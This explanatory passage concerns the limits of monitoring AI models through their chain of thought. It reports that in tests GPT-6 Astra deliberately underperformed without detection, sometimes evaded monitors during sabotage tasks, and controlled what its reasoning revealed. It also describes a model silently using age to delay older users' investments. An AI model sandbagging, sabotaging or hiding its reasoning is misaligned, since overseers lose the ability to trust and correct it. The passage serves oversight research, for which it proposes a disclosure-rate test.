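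More capable models are not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes avoided detection while carrying out sabotage tasks.

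OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. It still concludes that researchers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

The tests on Astra concern deliberate concealment, but a model is more likely to leave absorbed factors unmentioned without intending to hide them. For example, a model may delay older users' investments because its training linked age to caution without producing any tendency to mention the link, much as a judge may be unaware of favoring a sympathetic party. The model could omit the factor even if every sentence it writes is honest.

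The experiments on legal decisions provide little direct evidence about this. The JudiFair sentencing audit collected no reasons, and Wu's jury study discarded verdicts whose reasons did not support them. A direct test would make counterfactual edits, ask for reasons each time and calculate

disclosure rate = changed decisions whose reasons mention the edited factor / all changed decisions

The researcher would repeat each version to rule out random changes. A mention of the factor would count only if it acknowledged that the factor influenced the result, since a judge or a model can mention a fact and give it no weight. If models usually acknowledged the factors that changed their results, reading their reasons would be a useful safeguard. Otherwise, supervisors would have to change the factor and compare the results, for example by submitting the restaurant request once for a user of 74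 and once for a user of 44.
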